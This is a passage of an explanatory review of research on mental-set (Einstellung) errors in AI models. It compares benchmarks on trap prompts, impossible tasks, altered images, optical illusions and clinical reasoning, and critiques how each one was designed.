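To cover more situations, Li and colleagues wrote 500 prompts that combine four kinds of misleading cue (nearness, speed, low cost and a name that sounds right) with five kinds of constraint. They ran each prompt ten times on each of 14 models. Basic trap cases make up 142 of the prompts, and the rest include control cases and versions with stronger or weaker cues.

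The table gives the average accuracy on those 142 trap cases, next to ten models' results on a smaller, stricter set of 100 pairs.

| Constraint | Example | 500-prompt set, trap cases right, % | 100 pairs, trap cases right, % | 100 pairs, over-application in control cases, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The object must be present | The car must be at the car wash | 61.5 | 72.9 | 18.8 |
| The means must be able to do the job | Nobody can carry a sofa home on foot | 91.0 | 92.3 | 20.6 |
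| A precondition must hold | The car has a flat tyre | 93.3 | 99.5 | 21.5 |
| The service must be on offer | A petrol station doesn't repair tyres | 83.9 | 99.6 | 21.4 |
| The steps or timing must work | The shop has already closed | 81.7 | 99.7 | 28.0 |

Constraints that require an object to be present are the hardest in both sets. In the larger set, accuracy on them ranged from 29.4 per cent for Llama 4 Scout to 91.1 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models over-applied these constraints about as often as other types, so the extra difficulty comes from missing them more often.

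The strength of the cue also matters. In 19 scenarios, the researchers kept the constraint the same and changed only how strongly the text suggested the wrong answer. Average accuracy rose from 70.0 per cent with a strong cue to 76.1 with a medium one and 84.3 with a weak one. A mental set would produce this pattern, since the required knowledge was the same each time.

The larger set is less useful for measuring over-application, because many of its control cases differ from the trap cases in more than the constraint. For example, the control in the car wash pair is about picking up a gift card from the car wash counter for a friend's birthday. The two versions differ in length by ten words on average. The automated grader that marked the answers could also see the constraint, which can bias the marks.

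### One hundred matched pairs

For the smaller set, Li and colleagues made the trap and control cases nearly identical, differing in length by at most two words. Two auditors had to agree that only the intended fact differed. Five people rated each version, and a pair stayed only if at least four preferred the exceptional answer in the trap case and at least four preferred the usual answer in the control.

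The car wash scenario may have failed this check. The researchers dropped 15 scenarios that still failed after a rewrite, and the label of the larger set's main car wash scenario appears among them. That would fit the earlier poll, in which 71.5 per cent of people said "drive", short of four in five.

In July 2026 the researchers gave ten models each version seven times, with two answers to choose from. The table lists the models by balanced accuracy.

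| | Exceptional answer in trap cases (p_A) | Exceptional answer in control cases (p_R) | Selectivity (S) | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.94 | 0.23 | 0.71 | 0.86 |
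| Qwen3-32B | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.87 | 0.24 | 0.64 | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.71 |
| Human raters | 0.97 | 0.10 | 0.87 | 0.93 |

All ten models over-applied constraints more often than they missed them. Claude Opus 4.6 never missed one, but it gave the exceptional answer in 18 per cent of the control trials. It would rank first on the trap cases alone, but it ranks fourth when the control cases are included. Including them raises DeepSeek R1 from fifth to second.

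The models still missed constraints of the car wash type, where an object has to be present. GPT-5.4 was right in 47 per cent of trials on these 16 scenarios and in every trial with the other four kinds of constraint. In one of the 16, the question is whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on a car, and the models answered "drive" only 46 per cent of the time on average.

Another version of each trap case stated the constraint outright, which raised Llama 4 Scout's accuracy from 80 to 97 per cent and GPT-5.4's from 92 to 97. Adding a clause of similar length that didn't mention the constraint made almost no difference. The gains suggest that these models had missed the constraint rather than noticed and dismissed it. Prompts that only told a model to look for such constraints had much less effect on selectivity.

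*LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (2026) found a more mixed pattern among 14 models. Seven gave the exceptional answer too readily, five were roughly balanced, and two, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B, more often missed the constraint. GPT-5.4 was among the balanced models, with accuracies in the trap and control cases no more than nine points apart, compared with 22 points in Li and colleagues' 100 pairs. GPT-OSS-120B also missed constraints more often than it over-applied them in their 500-prompt set, but not in the 100 pairs. Whether a model more often misses or over-applies constraints therefore seems to depend partly on the scenarios. There is good evidence that many models over-apply constraints, but it is less certain that nearly all of them do.

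### How do people compare?

The human raters' selectivity was 0.87, about the same as DeepSeek V4 Pro's and higher than the other nine models'. Li and colleagues warn that this figure is optimistic, because the same ratings decided which pairs stayed in the set. If two of the five raters preferred the "wrong" answer to a scenario, the researchers rewrote or dropped the scenario instead of counting a human error. No rating panel could therefore score below 80 per cent on either version of a pair in the final set, however confusing people found the rejected scenarios.

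The raters also had written instructions and training, and the same people did all three rounds of checking, so they saw revised versions of 40 scenarios they had already rated. A fairer comparison would give the finished set to new people. The 10,000 people who answered the car wash question had no part in choosing it, but that poll covers only one trap case and no control.

Balanced accuracy weights both kinds of error equally, though one is often worse than the other. Someone who walks to a car wash can't wash the car, while someone who drives 50 metres to collect a gift card only wastes a little fuel. Much of the over-application may be as harmless as the long method was for Luchins's students on the problems where it still worked. It matters more as evidence about reasoning, because if a model answers "drive" whether or not the errand requires the car, its right answer in the trap case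 doesn't show that it noticed the constraint.

### Calculations for impossible errands

*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, July 2026) tests unstated facts with SaliTrap, a benchmark of 1,145 requests for help with tasks that can't work. In one, a user asks how many trips it will take to move 300 kilograms of sand with an ordinary open funnel, and what the trips will cost, at no more than 8 kilograms per load and 8 yuan per trip. The arithmetic is easy, but the sand would run out of the bottom of the funnel. In another, a student plans to start studying the day after tomorrow to raise their score on an exam whose results are already out.

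The requests contain six numbers on average, which encourage the model to calculate. To pass, a model has to point out that the task is impossible and decline to plan it. A response that mentions the problem but plans the task anyway fails.

| Model | Identified the problem and declined, % | Mentioned the problem but complied, % |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 54.8 | 13.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 45.5 | 21.7 |
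| Claude Opus 4.6 | 44.5 | 13.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.2 | 21.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27.7 | 22.9 |
| GLM-5.1 | 27.1 | 44.0 |
| Kimi K2 | 23.9 | 42.4 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 23.8 | 16.1 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 | 18.0 | 21.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14.4 | 33.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 12.1 | 27.8 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 8.8 | 23.8 |

These scores are far lower than those on the 100 pairs, partly because of how the researchers chose the items. They tried each candidate on one of four strong models (Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) and kept it only if the model failed. If the model spotted the problem, they rewrote the request to hide it better. These four models are also among the 12 tested, so the items may be unusually hard for them in particular. Wu and colleagues say the benchmark is meant to expose weaknesses, not to estimate how often models fail in everyday use.

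SaliTrap doesn't control for over-application. Every task is impossible, and none is paired with a feasible version, such as one in which the user has a bucket instead of a funnel. A model that called every request impossible would score 100 per cent. In Li and colleagues' terms, the benchmark measures p_A but not p_R, so it can't measure a model's selectivity.

The two benchmarks also rank some models very differently. DeepSeek V4 Pro came first on the 100 pairs and tenth of 12 on SaliTrap. Choosing the workable option from two is a different task from telling a user that a whole plan is impossible, and a model may be good at only one of them. Neither benchmark has results for models released since July 2026.

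SaliTrap provides evidence that models sometimes notice a deciding detail and fail to act on it. GLM-5.1 mentioned the problem but completed the task anyway in 44 per cent of its responses. Some of these responses may be reasonable, since it could help a user to hear that a funnel won't hold sand and that a bucket of the same capacity would take 38 trips.

Wu and colleagues also report that GLM-5.1 complied in 86.2 per cent of cases after recognising the problem, but that figure excludes responses in which it recognised the problem and declined. Including them lowers the share to about 56 per cent, based on the published rates.

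To find out whether the models knew the relevant facts, the researchers took responses of this kind from four models and asked again about the impossible premise, without the errand or the numbers. The models then answered correctly more than 90 per cent of the time. Wu and colleagues conclude that the models have the knowledge and that the framing of the task suppresses it. But all these responses had already mentioned the problem, so it isn't surprising that the models could identify it again. The researchers didn't repeat the check on responses that never mentioned the problem, where the model might not have known.

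## Do models notice something odd in a picture or a dataset?

A model that says a five-legged dog has four legs may be unable to tell four legs from five, or it may be able to tell them apart but answer based on how many legs dogs usually have. If nobody has asked about the legs, it may also not mention the extra one because the question was about something else. Treating questions about the odd feature separately from tasks that never mention it helps distinguish these explanations.

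A vision-language model accepts pictures as well as text. Its vision encoder turns the picture into numbers, which a language model then processes together with the question.

### Counting the legs of a five-legged dog

In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) altered pictures of familiar things and asked models to count the changed feature. For the animal pictures, they had an image generator add a leg to 23 birds and 68 mammals, and discarded any where the extra leg wasn't clear. The questions were neutral, such as "How many legs does this animal have?"

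They tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. All five models answered every question about 66 unaltered pictures correctly. On the altered ones, they averaged:

| Altered pictures | Example | Right, % | Familiar but wrong answer, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | A bird with three legs | 2.1 | 94.1 |
| Logos | An Adidas logo with four stripes | 6.1 | 93.0 |
| Flags | A flag with a star too many | 9.3 | 88.9 |
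| Chess pieces | A starting position with a piece missing | 26.3 | 67.9 |
| Game boards | A Sudoku grid with an extra row | 2.3 | 93.5 |
| Patterned grids | One cell that breaks the pattern | 22.4 | 43.5 |

Across these six groups, the models answered correctly 11.4 per cent of the time and gave the familiar number 80.1 per cent of the time, which accounts for about nine in ten of their errors. Vo and colleagues report a higher overall accuracy, 17.05 per cent, because they include a seventh group of yes-or-no questions about optical illusions, where guessing would score 50 per cent.

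Unlike the rest, the patterned grids are Vo and colleagues' own invention, so the models can't have learned the answers in training. The number of marks per cell rises steadily towards the centre, except in one cell. When the models miscounted that cell, 56 per cent of their answers matched the number expected from the surrounding cells. The picture itself seems to have created a short-term set, much as the practice problems did for Luchins's students.

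Prompting the models to look more carefully made little difference. Overall accuracy rose from 17.05 per cent to 19.75 per cent when Vo and colleagues asked the models to double-check their answers, and to 18.92 per cent when the team instead told them to rely only on what was visible. Asking the models to locate each leg before counting raised accuracy on the animal pictures from 2.1 to 2.8 per cent.

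### Can the models see the extra leg?

People can easily see the extra legs. Vo and colleagues showed the animals to 78 people for 0.2 to 2 seconds. Those who had 0.2 seconds counted the legs correctly on half the altered animals, and those who had 2 seconds got 93.75 per cent right. Like Bruner and Postman's students with the trick cards, people gave the familiar answer more often when they had less time to look.

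Low resolution doesn't explain the models' errors either. Widening the pictures from 384 to 1,152 pixels raised the models' overall accuracy by less than three percentage points. Moondream-2B, a tiny model trained to mark the position of each object it counts, gave the right answer for 74 per cent of the altered animals.

The larger models' own encoders might still fail to record the extra leg. To check this, Vo and colleagues trained a simple classifier to sort pictures of mammals into four-legged and five-legged, using the numbers that the encoder of a small model, LLaVA-OneVision, produced for each picture. The classifier was right 95 per cent of the time. The complete model was right 50 per cent of the time, no better than guessing, and answered "four" for 99 per cent of the five-legged animals.

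This suggests that the model received the information but didn't use it. However, the classifier learned from thousands of labelled examples, and it could have picked up traces of the image editing instead of counting legs. The complete model was also only 66 per cent accurate at telling four plain rectangles from five. Rectangles have no usual number, so part of its trouble was with counting in general.

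*Beyond Perception Errors* (2026) gives a cleaner comparison. Two small models, Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 7B, got none of Vo and colleagues' altered animals right but scored close to 100 per cent on the animal questions in an unbiased version of the counting test. The models could evidently count in pictures of animals when the familiar answer didn't interfere.

Other models still miscount even when they stop giving the familiar answer. Vo and colleagues showed o4-mini a normal animal and a five-legged one, each with the correct leg count, then told it that the next animal had an unusual number of legs. The share of familiar answers fell from 97 to 13 per cent, but accuracy rose only from 0.2 to 8.3 per cent. In the remaining 79 per cent of its answers, o4-mini gave some other wrong number.

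GPT-4.1 improved from 9.5 to 60.8 per cent with the same hint. However, three-quarters of the test animals had five legs, like the example, so a model could get most of them right by repeating "five" without counting. Giving the same hint with normal animals would show whether the model was counting.

Removing the background also had mixed effects. For the animals, this meant removing everything except the part of interest, which makes the subject harder to recognise. Across all seven groups, familiar answers fell by 41 points but correct answers rose by only 21, so other mistakes replaced about half of the lost familiar answers. Expectation probably explains most of the original errors, in the sense that it determines which wrong number the models give, but the models would not necessarily count correctly without it.

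### Have newer models closed the gap?

Vo and colleagues later added two models to their test. Grok-4 scored 17.7 per cent overall, about the same as the first five models. GPT-5 scored 30.7 per cent, but most of its improvement came from the chess pieces, where it got 84.7 per cent right, compared with 4.8 per cent on the animals.

*CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) is the largest replication. The researchers made 554 pairs of pictures that differ only in the number of some part, such as a rabbit with two ears and one with four. They chose mostly small numbers so that any model that can count at all should answer correctly. Each question had four possible answers, and the researchers switched off reasoning in all 16 models.

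The models averaged 91.6 per cent on the normal pictures and 49.5 per cent on the altered ones. People scored 98.9 and 97.5 per cent. These figures are slightly higher than a typical person would score, because each answer was the majority vote of 25 people. Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest score of any model on the normal pictures, 96.9 per cent, but only 47.5 per cent on the altered ones. Two open-weight models, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B, did better on the altered pictures, scoring 64.6 and 62.1 per cent.

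When the models got altered pictures wrong, they gave the familiar number 77 per cent of the time. Random errors would have matched it about a third of the time, because there were three wrong options. When the models had to supply the number themselves, about 74 per cent of their errors were the familiar number.

Models seem to get the familiar number from recognising the picture rather than from the wording of the question. When Alzahrani and colleagues replaced names such as "parrot" with "animal", the results barely changed. Blurring everything except the part to be counted raised accuracy by 4.3 points, and so did a warning that some pictures might be altered. But weak counting was again part of the problem. Accuracy on the altered pictures fell from 69 per cent when the right answer was two to 20 per cent when it was seven or more. Accuracy on the normal pictures showed no such decline,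 presumably because a model can give the usual number of legs on a spider without counting them.

The average of 49.5 per cent can't be compared directly with the 11.4 per cent in Vo and colleagues' six groups, because the tests are too different. Many of the changes in *CounterCount* are larger than one extra leg, and a model that guesses among four options is right a quarter of the time. Findings on model size also conflict. Vo and colleagues found that the larger of two Qwen models gave the familiar answer more often, 68 per cent against 53. Alzahrani and colleagues found the opposite in most of the model families they tested.

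By October 2026, a public leaderboard listed ByteDance's Seed 2.1 Pro at 83.6 per cent on Vo and colleagues' benchmark. If the score is comparable with theirs, the best models have closed most of the gap on this test. But this overall figure doesn't show how the model did on the animals, or whether it used software tools to enlarge the pictures. When o4-mini had such tools, it used them for 30 per cent of the questions and got 52 per cent of those right, compared with 25 per cent overall. The tools helped less with the animals, where o4-mini was right only 8 per cent of the time even when it used them.

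Reasoning might also help newer models, but *CounterCount* tests this only on four open-weight ones, whose accuracy rose by an average of 3.8 points. It reports no results with reasoning for its two closed models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna. The gap persisted in 2026 for models that answer without reasoning first, but it may be much smaller for the strongest models with reasoning and tools.

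### Illusions that aren't there

The altered animals test whether models miss an exception. With pictures, over-application can mean seeing an optical illusion in an ordinary scene.

Ullman (2024), in *The Illusion-Illusion*, took ten famous illusions and removed the trick from each. He replaced the drawing that can be seen as either a duck or a rabbit with a plain duck. In another illusion, arrowheads make two lines of equal length look unequal, so he drew lines of very different lengths. He also made simple control pictures to check that the models could answer the basic question, such as which of two lines is longer. Fascendini and colleagues later used the same idea for their altered riddles.

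Three of the eight models, GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Gemini Pro, recognised the real illusions but also treated most of the imitations as illusions. The other five did poorly on all kinds of picture, so we can infer little from their errors about the effect of expectation. When Ullman began the question with "In the following visual illusion", the three stronger models called all or nearly all of the imitations illusions. That result is weaker evidence of rigidity, because Ullman had falsely told them that the imitations were illusions.

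The three stronger models sometimes reported illusions even in Ullman's controls, which he had designed to look like nothing in particular. So the controls didn't fully establish that the models could answer the basic questions. With only ten illusions and one imitation of each, the study shows that the error exists but not how common it is.

Vo and colleagues ran a larger version with six illusions, using the original pictures and altered ones that reverse the right answer. In the Ebbinghaus illusion, for example, two circles of the same size look different because of the circles around them, while in the altered picture they really are different sizes. The last column gives the selectivity calculated from their results, counting the reversed answer as the exceptional one.

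| Model | Original illusions, % right | Altered illusions, % right | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.2 | 26.5 | 0.00 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 42.7 | 65.9 | 0.09 |
| GPT-4.1 | 92.2 | 5.1 | −0.03 |
| o3 | 91.7 | 9.1 | 0.01 |
| o4-mini | 90.4 | 12.1 | 0.03 |

Neither GPT-4.1 nor Claude 3.7 Sonnet could tell the original pictures from the altered ones much better than chance. GPT-4.1 nearly always gave the textbook answer, which made it look like an expert on the originals. Claude gave the reversed answer somewhat more than half the time whichever picture it saw, which made it look the most observant on the altered pictures. These results alone can't show whether a model misperceived the pictures or relied on what it expected to see, since a model that can't compare two circles also has a selectivity of zero.

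To separate them, researchers need to know whether a model can see the difference in question. *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder* (2026) reports such a check on Anthropic's Haiku and Sonnet models. In control pictures with a real difference of 10 per cent, Haiku chose the larger side 77 per cent of the time without reasoning and every time with it. Sonnet chose it at least 99 per cent of the time either way. Both did much better than the models from 2024 and 2025, but the check covers only one company's models and doesn't include anything like Ullman's duck.

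In the same study, the models' answers depended heavily on the wording of the question. When asked about the physical facts of real illusions, Haiku gave the illusory answer 13 per cent of the time without reasoning and 3 per cent with it, and Sonnet gave it less than 1 per cent of the time. When asked how the picture looked, both models gave the illusory answer 71 to 89 per cent of the time, even after the prompt had stated the true one. That is arguably correct, because the lines do look unequal to people. A question such as "Which line is longer?" could be read either way, so a test for rigidity should make clear that the question is about the real lengths.

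### When nobody mentions the gorilla

In all these tests, the question pointed to the odd feature. People often miss odd things when their task is about something else, even if they are large and in plain view.

In 2013, Drew and colleagues asked 24 experienced radiologists to look for small growths, called nodules, in lung scans. They had inserted a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, in the last scan. According to *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, 20 of the 24 did not report it, although they spent an average of 5.8 seconds on the images that contained it. Eye tracking showed that 12 of the 20 had looked straight at it. The radiologists may have passed over the gorilla because it was dark and they were searching for nodules, which were bright.

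Poor eyesight probably doesn't explain those 12, but the experiment doesn't show whether they failed to register the gorilla or saw something and thought it irrelevant. Lack of medical knowledge doesn't explain the result either. *The invisible 800-pound gorilla* notes that four of the radiologists noticed the gorilla and none of the novices did, so expertise may have helped slightly here.

In an older experiment from 1999, Simons and Chabris asked people to count a team's basketball passes in a video where a person in a gorilla suit walks through the scene. About half of viewers who count the passes miss the gorilla, but hardly anyone misses it when simply watching. The video is the same, so the difference must come from the counting.

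In *A hypothesis is a liability*, Yanai and Lercher (2020) extended this comparison to data. They gave students an invented dataset with the body mass index and daily steps of 1,786 people. Plotting one against the other showed a waving gorilla. They asked one group to test three hypotheses, including whether men and women differed in their average number of steps, and to say whether they could conclude anything else. They asked the other group only what they concluded from the data.

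The odds of finding the gorilla were 4.8 times as high in the group without hypotheses, though that group was less than 4.8 times as likely to find it. If half of that group found the gorilla, for instance, about 17 per cent of the other group would have, roughly a third of the rate. With only 33 students and a p-value of 0.034, the size of the effect is very uncertain.

Many of the students with hypotheses never plotted the data, because they could test all three hypotheses without a plot. Unlike the radiologists, they never had the gorilla in view. Critics objected that the design distracted the students. In *The data-hypothesis conversation*, Yanai and Lercher reply that they had modelled the design on the basketball experiment. The objection seems partly fair, since the three hypotheses also gave that group more work. A third group with an equally long task that required a plot would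 help to separate the effect of having a hypothesis from the effect of not plotting the data.

A language model working on the same file could miss the gorilla because it computes the averages and correlations without drawing a plot, or because it draws one and doesn't recognise what it shows. To find out which, a researcher could give the model the finished plot and ask what it depicts. If the model answers "a gorilla" but doesn't mention one when it has the same plot and three hypotheses to test, it can recognise the picture and failed for another reason. If it finds the gorilla only when given the plot, it failed because it didn't look at one on its own. The researcher would also need a control dataset with no hidden picture.

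The impossible errands in SaliTrap pose a version of this problem in words, because nobody told the models that the funnel would leak. An impossible errand makes the requested answer useless, but averages and correlations are still correct when there is a gorilla in the data, so a model that ignores the gorilla may have done what the user asked. Whether it should have mentioned the gorilla depends on what the user would want to know, and someone about to publish the dataset would want to know about it.

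### Noticing what is missing

Something missing may be harder to notice than something added, because nothing draws attention to it. In *CounterCount*, Alzahrani and colleagues removed something from some pictures, such as one of an animal's four legs, and added something to others. Models gave the usual number for 64 to 67 per cent of the pictures with something removed, compared with 22 to 36 per cent of those with something added. Removing a leg and adding a leg both change the count by one, so counting ability alone is unlikely to explain the difference. The models seem to assume that the missing part is there.

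*AbsenceBench* (2025) examines how language models handle missing content. In text, as in pictures, it matters whether the user has asked about the gap. A model might notice that a termination clause is missing when told to compare two versions of a contract, but fail to mention it when summarising the shorter version. Giving the model both tasks would show whether it can't detect the omission or just doesn't check for one. Some of the contracts should be complete, as controls.

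## Do models miss the patient who does not fit the textbook?

Doctors learn diseases partly as patterns of age, symptoms and test results, and most patients fit a pattern well enough. The difficult cases seem to fit, but one finding points to a different diagnosis or treatment.

Researchers have built two medical tests to provoke the Einstellung effect in language models, and the results seem to conflict. On mARC, the best models of 2025 did about as well as physicians. On MedEinst, GPT-5 often kept a diagnosis after the finding that supported it had changed, and the researchers concluded that stronger models are more prone to this.

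### The patient with no brain

mARC, the "medical abstraction and reasoning corpus", has 100 multiple-choice questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. Kim, Podlasek and colleagues (2025), in *Limitations of Large Language Models in Clinical Problem-Solving Arising from Inflexible Reasoning*, wrote them so that a familiar cue suggests an answer that another detail rules out.

One question describes a lethargic 40-year-old man with "Nobrain syndrome", an invented condition in which he has no brain. He takes warfarin and aspirin, which both make bleeding more likely, and a recording of his brain activity lacks a normal rhythm. In an ordinary patient, these details would make a doctor worry about bleeding in the brain. The options are a CT scan for bleeding, an MRI scan for a stroke, a repeat recording, plasma and vitamin K to reverse the warfarin, or more history. GPT-4o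 chose the plasma and vitamin K, partly because of a possible bleed inside the skull.

Shidara, Prem and colleagues (2026), in *Advances in LLM Reasoning Enable Flexibility in Clinical Problem-Solving*, set out the logic of a similar question as a short proof:

1. Bleeding in the brain requires a brain.
2. This patient has no brain.
3. So he can't have bleeding in the brain, whatever drugs he takes.

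Blood thinners are a familiar cue to suspect a brain bleed, but a patient with no brain cannot have a brain bleed. There is no reason to order a head scan to look for one, so the right answer is to obtain more history.

Kim and colleagues tested models available in December 2024. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 50 per cent and o1 scored 48 per cent, while five physicians averaged 66 per cent. Several models scored no better than the 20 per cent expected from guessing. The researchers also asked each question 15 times, changing the patient's age by a few days, and found that the leading models' answers were more consistent than they were accurate. Many of the errors were therefore repeated, which chance alone wouldn't explain.

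In January 2026, Shidara and colleagues reported that Claude Opus 4.1 scored 75 per cent. The physicians' average was still 66 per cent, and the scores of Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 Fast did not differ significantly from theirs. Reasoning models also did better than their counterparts without reasoning, whereas on Jang and colleagues' altered puzzles, reasoning lowered the scores of three of four models.

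### Is "more information" always the right answer?

Kim and colleagues write that 53 per cent of the questions include an option to seek more data. They wanted to test whether a model can identify when there is enough information to act. The test only works if seeking more data is sometimes the wrong choice.

Someone outside the research team has posted a copy of the *M-ARC* questions and answers on the data-sharing site Hugging Face. Of the first 64 questions in that copy, 19 offer an option to obtain more history or clinical information, and that option is correct in all 19. The 53 per cent figure probably also counts options such as rechecking the blood pressure elsewhere or re-examining the patient lying down, which are also correct whenever they appear in these 64 questions.

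Oxygen is just as reliable an answer. Sixteen of the questions offer it as an option, and it is correct in all 16. Most of these questions describe a patient who has a dangerously low oxygen reading as well as an emergency such as a heart attack or appendicitis.

A person could exploit this without reading about the patients, by choosing more information when it was listed, choosing oxygen when that was listed, and otherwise guessing among the five options. They would get 19 + 16 = 35 questions right, plus about six of the other 29 by luck, for a score of 64 per cent. That is close to the physicians' average on the full set.

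The models got no feedback during the test, so they can't have learned this strategy from it. But a model trained to be cautious when information is missing would often be right without noticing the missing brain. Separate scores for questions with and without such an option would show how much caution contributed, but Shidara and colleagues don't report them.

One question counts against this explanation. In it, a four-year-old boy has broken legs after a car accident. He was born without a left arm and lost his right arm below the elbow a month ago. His blood pressure, taken from the right arm, is very low at 55/30. o1 chose to recheck it on his forehead and falsely claimed that special cuffs exist for this. GPT-5.1 rejected the recheck, so it wasn't just choosing to gather more data whenever it could.

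### Other limits of mARC

The official answer to the question about the boy is doubtful. Kim and colleagues treat his blood pressure reading as unreliable and say the doctor should "start maintenance IV fluids". But a cuff normally goes on the upper arm, which the boy still has. If the reading is correct, he needs fluids much faster than a maintenance drip supplies.

Other official answers are also open to dispute. In one question, set in 2020 at the height of the pandemic, a 23-year-old who was born without a tongue has a dry cough and complains that he can't taste anything. The official answer is to obtain more data, not to give him a rapid COVID-19 test. The missing tongue explains the lack of taste, but the cough would still be a good reason to test him. In another question, an 88-year-old with severe abdominal pain and low blood pressure refuses surgery. The official answer is oxygen,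 although his oxygen level is 95 per cent, and one of the rejected options is fluids and pain relief.

One of the better questions describes a case a busy doctor could plausibly face. A nursing-home resident arrives with a suspected stroke because one pupil is wide and doesn't react to light. That eye is glass, and the right answer is to send the resident home.

Kim and colleagues included a question if at least two of three physicians judged it reasonable for a medical graduate to answer. This helps to show that the test doesn't require specialist knowledge, but not that each official answer is the only defensible one.

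The questions also overlap, so the set tests far fewer than 100 separate ideas. Nine of the first 64 are about patients with no brain, and two others are identical except for a misspelling of "access". Shidara and colleagues report a margin of error of little more than one percentage point for Claude Opus 4.1's score, which is too narrow to account for this overlap.

The four leading models may also have been trained on the questions and answers, which have been online since February 2025, before any of those models came out. Shidara and colleagues report no check for this. They could have given each model the start of a question and asked it to continue, as Fascendini and colleagues did with riddles.

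The comparison with physicians is uneven too. The physicians had two hours for 100 questions, an average of 72 seconds each, whereas the reasoning models ran at their highest effort setting. Some questions include a full scan report. In the Luchinses' repeat of the water-jar experiment, students with less time were more prone to a mental set, and the same could be true of physicians.

Shidara and colleagues also separately analysed the 20 questions that most of the physicians got wrong. Claude Opus 4.1 was reliably right on 55 per cent of these, reliably wrong on 25 per cent and inconsistent on the rest. The researchers see this as evidence that strong models can avoid a fixation that affects people. But they chose these questions because most of the five physicians had got them wrong. At most two physicians could have been right on each question, which limited the group's score to 40 per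 cent; it was 36 per cent. A question that most physicians get "wrong" is also more likely than others to have a faulty official answer.

Finally, like SaliTrap, mARC has no control cases, such as a matching patient with a brain, so it can't measure over-application.

### Two patients who differ in one finding

MedEinst does have control cases. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *MedEinst*, wrote 5,383 pairs of patient descriptions covering 49 diseases.

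In one pair, a 22-year-old smoker has sudden, knife-like chest pain, shortness of breath, a fast heartbeat and low oxygen. Someone in his family has had a collapsed lung. The two cases differ only in his own medical history. In the control case, he has had a collapsed lung before, and the right diagnosis is another one. In the trap case, he has had a deep vein thrombosis, a clot in one of the larger veins, and the right diagnosis is a pulmonary embolism, a clot blocking an artery in the lung. The model in Chen and colleagues' example diagnosed a collapsed lung both times.

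The patients come from DDXPlus, a collection of computer-generated cases that lists several possible diagnoses for each patient, with a probability for each. Chen and colleagues kept patients whose true diagnosis and closest alternative differed in probability by less than half a percentage point. They then had a language model turn each patient's data into a first-person account, find what distinguished the true diagnosis from the alternative, and replace it with something typical of the alternative.

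GPT-5, DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the results. A pair stayed in the set if at least two of them agreed that the trap case pointed to the new diagnosis. When Chen and colleagues later tested the same three models on these pairs, none got both diagnoses right in more than 16 per cent of the pairs. The models may be able to recognise a diagnosis that they don't produce on their own, as seemed to happen with SaliTrap's impossible errands. Or they may have been too quick to accept a proposed diagnosis.

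Four experienced physicians also checked a sample of 1,500 pairs. They answered seven yes-or-no questions about each pair, including whether both patients were plausible and whether the diagnoses were appropriate. Chen and colleagues say that a valid pair had to pass all seven questions and that 96.1 per cent of the pairs met this standard, but they report a pass rate of 94.3 per cent on one of the questions. No more than 94.3 per cent of the pairs could have passed all seven, so either the standard was looser than described or one of the figures is wrong.

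Even if the check was sound, judging whether a diagnosis is appropriate is easier than making it. Chen and colleagues don't report how physicians would have diagnosed the patients, so we don't know how many of the traps would also mislead a doctor. The young man's earlier clot makes an embolism more likely, but it doesn't rule out a collapsed lung. A doctor would want a chest image before deciding, but the test doesn't allow one.

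### What does a trap rate of 52 per cent mean?

Chen and colleagues' main measure, the bias trap rate, counts only the pairs in which a model gets the control case right:

Bias trap rate = (pairs where the model gives the control's diagnosis both times) / (pairs where it gets the control right)

GPT-5 got 54.30 per cent of the controls right, or about 2,923. In the matching trap cases:

- It kept the old diagnosis in about 1,516, giving a trap rate of 51.87 per cent.
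- It switched to the right diagnosis in about 849, which is 15.78 per cent of all 5,383 pairs.
- It named some other disease in the remaining 558.

We can judge whether GPT-5's trap rate of 51.87 per cent is high by comparing it with the rates of two hypothetical models. The first picks at random between the two possible diseases for each patient. After getting a control right, it repeats that diagnosis half the time, so its trap rate is 50 per cent. The second doesn't use the changed finding at all, so it always gives both patients the same diagnosis and has a trap rate of 100 per cent.

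GPT-5's trap rate is almost the same as the coin-tosser's and far below the blind model's. So it didn't ignore the changed finding most of the time, unless its answers vary a lot by chance. Chen and colleagues don't report giving a model the same case twice, which would show how much its answers vary.

GPT-5 still showed some sign of favouring the old diagnosis. Unlike the coin-tosser, it had to come up with the two diseases itself, and it sometimes named a third. When it named one of the two in a trap case, it chose the old one 64 per cent of the time.

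The coin-tosser would also get both patients right in 25 per cent of pairs. No model in the study did that well, and the reasoning system that Chen and colleagues propose as a remedy also fell short, at 24.21 per cent. The comparison is unfair to the models, because the coin-tosser has only two options to choose from. But it shows that readers can infer little from a trap rate near 50 per cent.

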